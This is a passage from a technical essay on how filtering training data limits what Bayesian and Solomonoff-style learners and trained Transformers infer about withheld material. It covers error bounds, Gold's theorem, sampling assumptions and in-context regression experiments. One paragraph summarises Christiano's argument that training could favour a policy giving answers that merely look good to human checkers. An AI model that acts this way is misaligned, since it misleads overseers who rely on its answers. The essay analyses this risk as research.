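For a process with a 1,000-bit description, the total is at most about 347, however long the sequence is. On average, the predictor can therefore be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 35,000 steps. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes this theorem, which Solomonoff proved, as the main justification for using his method on long sequences of low complexity. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends the result from zeros and ones to any finite alphabet, such as a language model's vocabulary of tokens.

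### Histories that the generating process never produces

This bound limits an ideal learner's total expected error to a finite amount, but it does not guarantee that the learner will ever get withheld material right. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ weights each history by the probability that $\mu$ produces it, so a history that $\mu$ never produces has a weight of zero. One could arbitrarily change what Solomonoff's predictor predicts after all such histories without changing the left-hand side of the inequality.

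If $\mu$ generates pairs of numbers with even inputs only, the bound constrains what the predictor expects after "2" or "40", but not after "7". The process $\mu$ also does not define a right answer after "7", because that history has probability zero and the conditional probability is therefore zero divided by zero. Calling 8 the right answer assumes a larger process that covers all the numbers, of which the training data show only the even inputs.

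The guarantee also weakens gradually as histories become rarer. If a sequence drawn from $\mu$ has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering some region, the total error can average 347 over all sequences and still be 347,000 in those that enter the region. This matters for filtering because filters usually leave behind small amounts of the material they are meant to exclude.

Solomonoff considered a similar case, in which someone asks a system many questions about algebra until its errors are small, then suddenly switches to linguistics. Nobody would expect the errors to stay small. He explained that $k$, the description length of the process being learned, suddenly increases, because a process that can answer questions on both subjects has a much longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions. The theorem remains true because the longer description raises the amount of error it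 allows, but it therefore gives little assurance that the system will answer the first linguistics question correctly.

In that version of the theorem, and in a recent extension, the questions themselves can come from anywhere. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, note that the original bound is small only if the inputs and the rule for labelling them are *together* simple. Their example is a program that tells black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is easy, but any realistic process that generates films is extremely complicated. They therefore prove a bound that depends on the rule alone. If a program of $k$ bits computes the correct labels within a fixed time limit, and $e_n$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the wrong label on the $n$th input, then for any power $\gamma>1$

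$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}e_n^{\gamma}\;\le\;O\!\left(k^{1+\gamma}\log^{2\gamma}k\right)$$

and this holds for every possible sequence of inputs. (For $\gamma=1$ the sum can grow without limit, though very slowly, even when the correct label is always 0.)

This result covers a switch from even to odd inputs, but it assumes that when the predictor labels the $n$th input, it has already seen the correct labels of all the earlier ones. Suppose that hypothesis 2 is true and odd numbers stay as they are. A learner that receives corrections answers 8 when it is first given 7, is told that the answer was 7, discards hypothesis 1 and makes no more mistakes, but a learner whose training ended before the first odd number makes the same mistake on every odd number. The corrections after each answer keep the total error finite, and a filter removes them for the subject it filters out.

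### Realizability and identifiability

Claims that a learner will converge on the truth often rest on two assumptions. The first, realizability, is that the true process is among the learner's hypotheses and has a prior $w_\mu$ above zero. If $w_\mu$ is zero, $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ is infinite and the argument for the bound fails. A learner that considers only the two hypotheses about even and odd numbers will never come to believe that the rule subtracts 1 from odd numbers. Solomonoff's prior makes realizability easy to accept because it includes every computable process, but including so many loosens the bound, which grows with $K(\mu)$.

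But realizability does not guarantee the right answer about odd numbers. Even if both hypotheses are in the set with substantial priors, the learner will still give probability $1024/1025$ to the wrong answer when hypothesis 2 is true. A stronger form of the assumption is that the world's rule is itself a random draw from the learner's prior. The learner is then at least well calibrated and will be wrong about odd numbers in one world out of 1,025, but this assumes a great deal about how the world's rules arose.

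The second assumption is identifiability, which means that perfect knowledge of the data's distribution would single out one hypothesis. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that language models are not identifiable whenever some sequences have zero probability in training. Two models can then match the training distribution perfectly and still continue a zero-probability prompt differently.

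Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny artificial language. Every string in it is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so the counts must be equal and every a must come before every b. A prompt such as "abaa" has already broken the rule about order, but a continuation can still make the counts equal. Doing so does not lower the training loss. The researchers trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and found that it equalised the counts for 43.7% of such prompts, compared with zero before training. They then trained two more models with an extra loss term, one on examples that encouraged this behaviour and one on examples that discouraged it. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they equalised the counts. Since the loss cannot explain the 43.7%, the researchers attribute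 it to inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and its training procedure to fit some functions more readily than others. These biases have the same role in a network as the prior has in Bayes' rule.

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model given a prompt that was impossible in training should extrapolate the simplest theories consistent with the training data, an approach modelled on Solomonoff induction. In one of the paper's languages, every string begins with b and contains an even number of a's, and the test prompts begin with a. Three architectures had nearly identical test losses, between 0.274 and 0.277, but followed the even-number rule at different rates on these prompts. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, kept the number of a's even for 86% of them, compared with 59% for Mamba, a newer alternative to the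 Transformer, and 45% for the Transformer. Chance was 50%.

This is weaker evidence about extrapolation than it looks, because the Transformer was also below chance on ordinary prompts, so it had not properly learned the rule, and its results varied widely over five training runs. The Transformer did better than the other architectures on the more complex languages, including the one with equal numbers of a's and b's. Mészáros and colleagues found that no architecture did best on every language, so "the simplest theory" may well differ between architectures.

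Unlike in these languages, hardly any string of words in real text is strictly impossible. If every sequence has a positive probability, a perfect match to the training distribution would determine all of a model's behaviour. Reizinger and colleagues show that an almost perfect match does not. They start from a distribution that can learn a task from examples in its prompt. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and any sufficiently long prompt, they construct a second distribution that is within $\varepsilon$ of the first in KL divergence but fails at the task. The two differ only where the training distribution puts very little weight, so a developer would see almost no difference in their loss.

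### Whether more of the same data settles the matter

More data does not always settle unseen behaviour, as the even and odd numbers show. Every new example multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of their likelihoods. If the hypotheses agree on all the data that the restriction lets through, every ratio is 1, and the odds after a billion examples are the same as at the start. Hypothesis 2 can be written compactly as $x+\cos^2(\pi x/2)$, which equals $x+1$ at every even number and $x$ at every odd one, so no quantity of even numbers can distinguish it from Hypothesis 1. Wolpert makes the same point with two universes that have produced exactly the same scientific data so far but differ in experiments nobody has run. Scientists in one of them cannot use any of their data to tell which universe they are in.

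Some researchers worry about a version of this problem in which AI systems are trained on questions that people can check, and people then rely on their answers to questions that they cannot check. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a forum post, sets out an argument by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He compares a policy of giving accurate answers with a policy of giving whatever answers would look best to the people doing the training. The two policies earn the same reward where people can check the answers well. Christiano argues that the second may be much simpler, since it deals only in what people can verify. A simplicity prior would then favour the wrong policy, and training on more checkable questions of the same sort would not correct it. If the second policy's description were 10 bits shorter, the odds would again be 1,024 to 1, this time against the accurate policy. Nobody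 has measured these description lengths, and the argument uses an informal notion of simplicity, so it shows that this outcome is possible but does not predict it.

Christiano's proposed remedy is to change the prior. People would judge how plausible a body of background assumptions $z$ is, and how well it predicts the labelled examples, and a search would look for the $z$ that maximises

$$P(z)\prod_i P(y_i\mid x_i,z)$$

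where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the inputs and labels in the existing data. People would then use $z$ to label a random sample of the new cases, and a network trained on that sample would only have to imitate them on further cases of the same kind. The formula picks a single best $z$, although Christiano has said that he wants a full posterior. *Notes on Learning the Prior* is sceptical about the practical side, above all about what form $z$ could take if it has to hold everything a network would learn from the data while people can still use and evaluate it.

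Still, restricted data can settle unseen cases. If the learner knows that the rule is a polynomial of degree three or less, its values at four even numbers determine its values everywhere, including at odd numbers. The permitted data settle a withheld case exactly when all the hypotheses consistent with those data make the same prediction for it.

There are also cases in between, where the variety of the data matters more than the amount. Suppose a learner thinks it equally likely that one rule covers all numbers or that each last digit has its own rule. Every rule is equally likely to be "add 1" or "leave alone". After any number of examples that end in 0 and follow "add 1", the probability that 7 becomes 8 is 0.75. The probability rises to $33/34$, or about 0.97, once the learner has also seen "add 1" for inputs ending in 2, 4, 6 and 8. Five separate rules would all agree by chance only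 1 time in 16, so the agreement favours a single rule. Another million even numbers would leave the probability at $33/34$, because they add no new last digits.

This learner gave no prior probability to the hypothesis that one rule governs the even numbers and another the odd. If it had given that hypothesis any, seeing more varied even numbers would not have lowered the hypothesis's odds against the single rule, because the two differ only on odd numbers, which the data leave out. Such a hypothesis gets more weight when the boundary between its two rules is easier to describe. A filter that removed numbers at random would leave an irregular boundary, and a rule that changed there would take many bits to state. Developers who filter out a subject such as medicine use a boundary that already has a name, so the hypothesis that things work differently within that subject takes comparatively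 few bits to state.

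## Why it matters how the training samples were selected

In the example with even numbers, someone chose the training inputs without regard to the rule. Suppose instead that the person choosing dislikes exceptions. She always leaves out odd numbers if the rule treats them differently, and does so one time in 16 if it doesn't. A training set with no odd numbers is then 16 times more probable under hypothesis 2, in which odd numbers are an exception. For a learner that knows how she chooses, the odds for "add 1 to every number" fall from 1,024:1 to 64:1, even though the examples are the same.

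Filtering also selects training examples, so a gap in a learner's filtered text has two possible explanations. Either the writers never say such things, or they do and someone removed those passages.

### Strong and weak sampling

Psychologists who study generalisation distinguish two ways of choosing examples of a category for a learner. In weak sampling, someone picks items without regard to the category and then labels them, as when a forager picks every mushroom along a path and says which ones are edible. In strong sampling, someone picks items from the category itself, as when a forager fills a basket at random from all the edible kinds in the wood.

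Let $h$ be a hypothesis about which items belong to the category, and $|h|$ the number of items it includes. If all $n$ examples fit $h$, their likelihood is

$$P(D\mid h)=1\ \text{ (weak sampling)},\qquad P(D\mid h)=\frac{1}{|h|^{\,n}}\ \text{ (strong sampling)}$$

(Under weak sampling, the likelihood also includes the probability of picking those particular items, but this is the same for every hypothesis and cancels.) If any example does not fit $h$, the likelihood is zero in both cases.

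Under weak sampling, positive examples can only eliminate hypotheses, and the remaining hypotheses keep their relative weights. Under strong sampling, a smaller hypothesis's advantage over a larger one grows exponentially with $n$, the number of examples that fit both. Because of this effect, called the size principle, more examples can make a learner generalise less. A doctor who has found hormone levels between 50 and 60 in three healthy patients might allow that 70 is healthy too. If the next thirty healthy patients also have levels in that range, she should doubt it.

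*Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when the experiment made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, though even then they did not follow it consistently.

### Ten types of sentence or twenty

Suppose a small language allows 10 types of sentence, and a large one allows the same 10 and 10 more. Speakers of each language use all its types equally often. A learner starts out considering the two languages equally likely, then receives ten sentences, all from the 10 types that both languages allow.

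If the sentences reached the learner freely, each had probability $1/10$ in the small language and $1/20$ in the large one, so the odds for the small language are

$$\frac{(1/10)^{10}}{(1/20)^{10}}=2^{10}=1024$$

to 1. The learner gives the large language a probability of $1/1025$, and expects the next sentence to be of a missing type with half that probability.

Suppose the learner knows a filter removed the other 10 types. If the speakers use the large language, only sentences of the first 10 types get past the filter, and each type makes up a tenth of what remains. The likelihood is $(1/10)^{10}$ for both languages, so the odds stay at 1 to 1, whereas the same data nearly settled the question under free sampling. Even ten million filtered sentences would leave the odds unchanged.

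A learner may merely suspect a filter. Let $q$ be the prior probability that one is at work. After $n$ sentences of the first 10 types, the odds for the small language are

$$\frac{1}{q+(1-q)\,2^{-n}}$$

to 1. With $q$ at 1%, ten sentences give odds of about 91 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1. No amount of further text can push the odds past 100 to 1, because a filter explains a long silence as well as a short one.

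Filters also let some unwanted sentences through. Suppose the learner knows that the filter passes one in every 100. In the large language, the first 10 types then make up $10/10.1$ of the surviving text, so each sentence from those types favours the small language by a factor of 1.01. Ten such sentences barely change the odds, but a thousand make them about 21,000 to 1. The absence of unwanted sentences is therefore informative again, provided the learner has enough text and some idea of how often the filter fails.

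Next-token training scores a model on the probability it gives to the text itself, which makes it resemble strong sampling. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 20 types of sentence has a loss of about 4.32 bits per sentence, while one that spreads it evenly over only the 10 types in the data has a loss of about 3.32. Over ten sentences, this one-bit difference makes the text 1,024 times as probable under the second network. The second network has the lower loss whether speakers never use the other 10 types or a filter removes them, because the loss is computed on the text that remains after filtering.

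### Learning a language from positive examples alone

Linguists and psychologists have argued for decades about what learners can infer from never hearing a sentence, because children seem to learn a language from positive examples. Children hear what people say, but they get little correction and seem unwilling to use what they do get. If a child's grammar is too permissive, every sentence she hears will still fit it. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives the example of a child learning English whose grammar also allows sentences such as "Kicked Mary the boy". Nothing in ordinary English speech contradicts her grammar, yet children do end up with English and not some larger language. Many researchers have concluded that innate constraints must rule out the larger languages.

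Supporters of that conclusion often appeal to a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. Gold treats a language as a set of sentences. The learner receives an endless text that contains every sentence of the language at least once and no other sentences. After each sentence, it guesses the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. To learn a *class* of languages, a single learner must succeed on every possible text for every language in the class.

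No learner can learn the following class of languages. The first language, $L_1$, contains only "it is very cold". $L_2$ adds "it is very very cold", $L_3$ adds the sentence with three "verys", and so on without end. The class also contains $L_\infty$, which allows any number of "verys". An opponent who chooses the text can make any learner fail. The opponent repeats the one sentence of $L_1$ until the learner guesses $L_1$, then adds the sentence with two "verys" until the learner guesses $L_2$, and so on. If the learner never guesses some $L_n$, the opponent keeps supplying sentences from $L_n$ forever, and the learner fails on $L_n$. Otherwise, the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it never settles on $L_\infty$, even though the complete text is a legitimate text for $L_\infty$.

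Johnson shows that cognitive scientists have often misread this result. Some took it to mean that complicated grammars are hard to learn, but the proof depends only on how the languages nest, not on their internal structure. If a class contains only one language, a learner that always guesses that language succeeds, however intricate the language is. Others dismissed the theorem because real children have biases and limited memories, but the proof covers every function from texts to guesses, including every biased learner. Restricting the languages the learner might face can help by removing such a chain from the class.

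Gold's requirement that the learner succeed on *every* text also matters because it allows for an opponent who holds back any sentence for as long as he likes. Such an opponent is in effect a filter with no fixed end date, so the learner can never treat a sentence's absence as evidence that it is not in the language. The same was true when a filter had removed the other 10 types of sentence.

*‘Ideal learning’ of natural language* (Chater and Vitányi) rejects that requirement as unrealistic. A child hears "went" countless times and never "goed". If "goed" were a legitimate alternative, she would almost certainly have heard it by now, so she can infer that it isn't. Linguists call this indirect negative evidence. If speakers who accepted both forms said "goed" one time in 100, the probability of hearing "went" 1,000 times in a row would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. Gold's learner,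 however, must also succeed on a rigged text in which the first "goed" comes after a billion examples of "went".

Chater and Vitányi assume instead that some computable process $\mu$ generates the text, and their learner predicts with Solomonoff's prior. Let $\Delta_j$ be the probability that this learner gives, on average, to words that the grammar forbids at position $j$. Probability spent on forbidden words leaves less for the permitted ones. At best, the learner gives each permitted word $1-\Delta_j$ times its true probability, which makes its KL divergence from $\mu$ at that position at least $\Delta_j\log_2 e$ bits. The total divergence over the whole text is at most $K(\mu)$ bits, by the argument behind Solomonoff's error bound, so

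$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\Delta_j\;\le\;\frac{K(\mu)}{\log_2 e}=K(\mu)\ln 2$$

(The printed theorem gives the bound as $K(\mu)/\ln 2$, which is about twice as large and therefore also true.) For a process with a 1,000-bit description, the total is at most 693 over an infinite text, so the average over the first million words is below 0.0007 per word.

The learner could also err by being too strict. It never gives a computable text probability zero, but it might give an ordinary word far too low a probability. The paper also shows that, for any $f$ greater than $e$, the expected number of times the learner underrates the word that comes next by a factor of $f$ or more is at most $K(\mu)/\log_2(f/e)$. For a 1,000-bit process and a factor of 1,000, the bound is about 117 expected errors.

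These theorems do not contradict Gold's, because they start from different assumptions:

| | Gold's theorem | Chater and Vitányi |
|---|---|---|
| Who composes the text | anyone, in any order, as long as every sentence eventually appears | a computable process with fixed probabilities for each continuation |
| What counts as success | identifying the exact set of sentences | predictions whose expected error shrinks towards zero |
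| Which learners it covers | all of them | one ideal learner, which no computer can run exactly |
| Ungrammatical sentences in the text | none | none |
| Amount of text | unlimited | unlimited |

The more forgiving standard of success seems right for children. Two native speakers may disagree about infinitely many sentences, most of which nobody will ever say, and it would be strange to conclude that one of them had failed to learn English. But the probabilistic reply is far from explaining how a child learns. The process $\mu$ has to generate everything people say, so it must include whatever knowledge of the world affects their choice of words. $K(\mu)$ may therefore be enormous, which would make the bound loose. Chater and Vitányi say they have shown only that the information is present in the text in principle. They leave open how much text a particular construction requires and whether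 a learner with limited computing power could extract the information.

The learner in their proof can't distinguish a grammar from a filter. If a filter removes every sentence of some kind from the training data, then the process that generates the corpus is the speakers and the filter together, and the removed sentences count as forbidden. The theorem that addresses the worry about "goed" therefore also guarantees that an ideal learner will come to predict that the removed sentences won't appear.

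### Filtering on the question and filtering on the answer

So far the filter has removed whole types of sentence. Many tasks have a question $x$ and an answer $y$, and it matters a great deal which of the two the filter acts on. Let $k(x,y)$ be the probability that the filter keeps a given pair. Among the pairs that survive, the answers to a question have the probabilities

$$p(y\mid x,\text{kept})=\frac{k(x,y)\,p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}k(x,y')\,p(y'\mid x)}$$

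If the filter depends only on the question, $k$ is the same for every answer and cancels. The surviving answers are then a fair sample of the answers people give to that question, although there may be fewer of them. If the filter depends on the answer, $k$ does not cancel, and the surviving answers are a biased sample.

Statisticians have a general account of when one can disregard the process that removed the data. According to Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, a Bayesian can do so under two conditions. The data must be "missing at random", which in practice means that the chance of a value going missing depends only on values that one can still observe. A survey that loses older people's incomes more often than younger people's satisfies this condition if it still records everyone's age. A survey in which high earners conceal their incomes does not. (*Missing completely at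 random* is the stricter case in which, as *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains, every case has the same probability of going missing. A filter that deleted documents by tossing a coin would qualify.)

The other condition is that the parameter of the process that removes data be distinct from the parameter one wants to learn. In Bayesian terms, knowing the first must not be evidence about the second. The chooser who dislikes exceptions violates this condition because, although she looks only at the inputs, whether she leaves out the odd ones depends on the rule the learner is trying to find. Something similar happens if developers remove a subject *because* the true answers in it are dangerous. A learner that knew their reason would learn something about the answers from the removal alone.

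Selection that one can ignore in this sense may still do a lot of damage. A filter that removes every question on a subject does not distort any of the surviving answers, but it leaves none on that subject to learn from. The learner's predictions on that subject then come from its prior and from whatever indirect evidence the other subjects provide.

Filtering on the answer works differently. Suppose that 30% of the replies to some question are of type A and the rest are not, and a filter removes 90% of the type A replies. Out of every 100 replies, 3 of type A survive along with 70 others. The share of type A is now

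$$\frac{0.03}{0.03+0.70}=\frac{0.03}{0.73}\approx 0.041$$

Type A makes up 4% of the filtered replies, so an ideal predictor of the filtered text will give it a probability of about 4%. More filtered data will only make that estimate more precise.

Somebody who knows that the filter kept one type A reply in ten can recover the original 30% by multiplying the surviving 3 replies by 10. Without that knowledge, the surviving replies don't determine the original share, which could have been 4% with no filter, or 50% with a filter that removed about 96% of type A replies. If a filter removes all the type A replies, even knowing exactly how it worked doesn't help, because there are none left to multiply.

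Experiments suggest that people are sensitive to something like this difference. *Sampling frames, Bayesian inference and inductive reasoning* reports two studies in which people saw items that all had some property. Some participants learned that the items had been picked because they belonged to the same category, and others learned that they had been picked because they had the property. Picking by category resembles a filter on the question, and it explains why no other categories appear. Picking by property does not explain this, so the absence of other categories suggests that they lack the property. As the Bayesian model predicts, participants generalised more broadly when the items had been picked by category. The selector's intentions can matter too. People usually extend a property further when the examples that share it are diverse, but Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) found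 in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* that this depends on assuming that a helpful agent selected the examples.

In ordinary text, each token is an answer to the text before it and part of the question for the text after it. A filter that removes medical documents acts mostly on questions when the prompt is a discussion of drug dosages, because hardly any text with that beginning survives. When the prompt is "The doctor looked at the results and said", many novels and news stories survive, but the filter has selectively removed the continuations that became technical. A model trained on the remaining text would predict vaguer statements from doctors than the unfiltered text contains. Rathi and Radford's variant that switches off the loss on medical tokens is close to a pure filter on answers, because the network can still read a medical term as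 context but is never trained to predict one.

### Inferring what a filter removed without producing it

Filtered text often refers to what is missing from it. A corpus may contain reviews of a book it lacks, replies to a deleted message, or a textbook that refers to a missing chapter. An ideal predictor can use these references. Solomonoff's prior includes programs that generate the full text and then filter it. If the full text and the filter both follow simple rules, such a program may well be shorter than one that describes the remaining text with all its gaps, and it would then have more weight. The predictor's best explanation of the corpus would then contain a good account of the missing material. But the program also contains the filter, so it doesn't predict that the missing material will appear.

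For example, the learner with two candidate languages might know about the filter and give the large language a probability of one half. It then reads a surviving sentence that alludes to the 10 missing types. If that sentence is 50 times more probable when the speakers use the large language, the learner becomes 98% sure that the missing types exist. But the probability that the next sentence in the filtered corpus will be of a missing type remains zero.

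The same can happen with type A replies. If a surviving document reports that three in ten replies are type A, an ideal predictor might complete "the share of type A replies is" with "30%", yet produce type A in 4% of its own replies.

Chater and Vitányi give a formal result about production that explains the second figure. They imagine a learner that listens to a long conversation and then joins in, choosing its words with the same probabilities it uses to predict other people's. For any continuation $y$ of the text so far, $x$, the ratio of the learner's probability to the true one tends to 1 as the text grows:

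$$\frac{\lambda(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\to 1$$

Here $\lambda$ is Solomonoff's predictor, and the result holds with probability 1 as long as the true probability of $y$ stays above some fixed positive number. They present this as good news because a learner can come to speak indistinguishably from the community around it. They also call blending in a limited goal, because people want to express their own beliefs. If the corpus is filtered, the learner blends in with the community that remains after filtering, whatever the learner may have inferred about the original.

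A suitable prompt might change that, depending on what the learner assumes about the filter. Suppose the learner allows a 1% chance that the filter stopped working at the end of training. Before any prompt, and without the helpful remark, it gives the missing types a probability of 1 in 400 for the next sentence. If a prompt then contains a sentence of a missing type, which a working filter would have removed, the learner concludes that the filter is off and the language is the large one. It now expects half of all further sentences to be of the missing types. Suppose instead that the learner assumes a permanent filter that lets through 1 in 100 sentences of the missing types. The same prompt also makes it certain that the language is the large one, but it treats the prompt as a leak and gives the missing types a probability of only about 1% for the next sentence. The filtered corpus can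 help the learner choose between these assumptions. If the language is the large one, a thousand sentences without a leak are about 21,000 times more probable under a filter that never leaked than under one that lets through 1 in 100. But filtered text cannot show whether a filter that worked throughout training still works afterwards.

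## Tests of whether trained networks predict as Bayesian learners would

The learners in the last two sections weigh every hypothesis exactly. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, keeps a single set of weights and adjusts it step by step. It computes no explicit posterior, so researchers have to test whether the trained network predicts as a Bayesian learner would.

When a network uses the examples in a prompt to make predictions, which researchers call in-context learning, it may combine them as Bayes' rule would. Training itself may also select among possible networks roughly as Bayes' rule weighs hypotheses. The clearest experiments use artificial numerical tasks, because researchers can calculate the ideal predictions for them.

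### Regression tasks withheld from pretraining

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, pretrained Transformers on linear regression and limited which regression problems the training data contained. Each task has a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers. The model receives up to 16 pairs, each made of an input $x$ (also eight numbers) and a target

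$$y=w^{\top}x+\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2=0.25$. It has to predict each target from the pairs before it. The researchers drew $M$ hidden vectors from a normal distribution and built every pretraining sequence from one of them, with fresh inputs and noise each time. The training data excluded all other vectors.

They compared the model with two ideal predictors, each of which makes a posterior prediction from a different prior. One prior gives equal weight to the $M$ training tasks and none to anything else. The resulting estimate of $w$ for the $k$th target is

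$$\hat w_k=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}\bigl(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j\bigr)^2\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}\bigl(y_j-w^{(l)\top}x_j\bigr)^2\right)}\;w^{(i)}$$

This is an average of the training tasks, in which a task counts for more the better it fits the pairs so far. No predictor has a lower expected loss on the pretraining distribution. The other predictor is ridge regression, whose prior is the whole normal distribution that the tasks came from:

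$$\hat w_k=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}\mathbf{y}$$

Here $X$ and $\mathbf{y}$ contain the earlier inputs and targets, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is ordinary least squares with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients towards zero and has less effect as the number of pairs grows. No predictor does better on new tasks from the same distribution.

A smaller case shows how the two predictors differ. Suppose $w$ is a single number, pretraining contained only the slopes 1 and 3, and a prompt comes from a new task with slope 2.5. Every pair is $x=1$, $y=2.5$, with no noise. After one pair, the average over training tasks weights slope 3 about 55 times as heavily as slope 1 and gives an estimate of 2.96. After ten pairs the estimate is 3.00, and more pairs do not change it, because 2.5 has zero prior probability. Ridge regression gives 2.00 after one pair, 2.44 after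 ten and 2.49 after a hundred. A model can therefore solve withheld tasks only if it departs from the predictor that minimizes its training loss.

Raventós and colleagues found that their Transformers departed from the Bayesian average over training tasks when trained on enough different tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the model performed like that average, very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it did much better than the average on new tasks, but its pretraining loss was slightly higher than it could have been.

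The researchers then kept the number of tasks fixed and trained on more sequences from each. Below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra training made the model specialise in those tasks, as one would expect. Above the threshold, it brought the model closer to ridge regression, even on tasks it had never seen. Lack of exposure to the training tasks does not explain this, because each of 32,768 tasks comes up about 3,900 times in a standard run of 128 million sequences.

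The researchers also tested whether the model handled new tasks only because it remembered the training tasks imprecisely. They replaced each training task in the first predictor's prior with a small normal distribution around it, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The Transformer still beat this blurred predictor. The threshold also rose only in proportion to the number of dimensions, from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks at 8 dimensions to $2^{16}$ at 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. A model that only interpolated between nearby training tasks would have needed far more of them.

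Still, the training tasks were drawn at random from a family of tasks, and the withheld tasks were the rest of that family. Removing a region with a simple description, such as every vector whose first number is positive, would have been closer to filtering out a subject.

### Functions outside the pretraining mixture

Models did much worse on a kind of function that pretraining had left out altogether. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, pretrained a Transformer on about a billion sequences from a mixture of function families. One mixture was half "dense" linear functions, which used all 20 inputs, and half "sparse" ones, which used only two. Given 16 examples, the model did about as well on each family as a model pretrained on that family alone. A Bayesian learner would do the same, since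 it would infer the family from the examples and then the function within it. But a model pretrained only on sparse functions did poorly on dense ones, and vice versa, though both are linear.

Another model, trained on straight lines and sine waves, predicted well when the examples in its prompt came from just one of the two. The researchers then gave it examples from a weighted sum of a line and a wave. It made sensible predictions of the dominant type when one component dominated, but its predictions were erratic when both mattered. The model also broke down on waves with extreme frequencies, though it coped with fairly rare ones. Waves in the training data had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of the billion training sequences would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

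A Bayesian learner would not necessarily have coped with the sums either. After a billion sequences without a sum, the size principle gives it a strong reason to conclude that sums do not occur. If the training data has no noise, a prompt from such a sum also has probability zero under both families, so the posterior is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. With noise, the posterior would give an answer, the nearest line or wave, and Yadlowsky and colleagues say that their results with noise were similar. The failures are therefore mainly evidence against the hope that a Transformer's own inductive biases will let it combine what it has learned. The researchers are cautious about extending these results to language, since they could not get a version with tokens instead of continuous numbers to train well, and they point out that nobody has a clear definition of a "function family" or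 a "combination" for ordinary text.

The same reasoning about absence seems to make the Raventós result harder to explain. New regression tasks never occurred in that training data either. Thousands of repetitions of the same tasks are overwhelming evidence that the tasks come from a fixed list, so something must have counted against that hypothesis.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose that what counts against the list is its length. They treat the two reference predictors as rival hypotheses about the training data. The memorising predictor has to store every training task, so its description grows with the number of tasks $D$. The generalising predictor needs only a short formula. Training then updates the odds between them. After $N$ steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour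 of memorising is

$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\ln 2\,\bigl(K_M(D)^{\beta}-K_G(D)^{\beta}\bigr)$$

$\Delta L$ is how much memorising lowers the average loss on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the description lengths of the memorising and generalising predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data for each. They obtained the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ by fitting the formula to trained models. The predicted output is an average of the two predictors' outputs, with weights set by these odds.

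Early in training, $N$ is small and the complexity term outweighs the loss term, so the model generalises. But memorising fits the data better, and with enough steps the loss term becomes larger. At moderate values of $D$, the Transformers' error on new tasks accordingly fell at first and then rose. Adding tasks delays the switch to memorising, both because the list gets longer and because the two predictors' outputs become more alike, which shrinks $\Delta L$. If $\Delta L$ becomes small enough, the model may never switch in any realistic amount of training.

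The researchers tested the formula on regression, on classification and on guessing the contents of an urn from a sequence of balls. They fitted the three constants to part of the results from each set of 11 training runs and predicted the rest. The fit was very close, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression and 92% agreement for classification. In three classification conditions, though, they had to multiply the code size of the generalising predictor by five to make the formula work. These results also cover only sequences from tasks in the training data, and the researchers leave the same analysis of new tasks to future work.

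Raventós and colleagues had trained a small model for four times as long and found that above the threshold it kept approaching ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that a model can approach ridge regression and the memorising predictor at the same time, and that in their own runs it approached the memorising predictor faster. They argue that generalisation above the threshold may be temporary but last too long for its end to be observed. Their example has 256 and 512 tasks, much less noise and a different network, so it does not settle what happens at 32,768 tasks.

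The two papers also use the word "Bayesian" differently. The 2023 paper calls the model non-Bayesian because its predictions diverge from those of the best predictor for the prior over training tasks. Wurgaft's team calls the same behaviour approximately Bayesian, using a prior over strategies that favours short ones. The second description seems more useful for withheld behaviour, since it explains when the model will depart from its training distribution. However, its formula departs from Bayes' rule by making evidence grow in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$ rather than $N$. Without $\alpha$, the formula predicted that the model would memorise much too soon. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a hundred times as much data would provide only ten times as much evidence.

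### Whether gradient descent samples from a posterior

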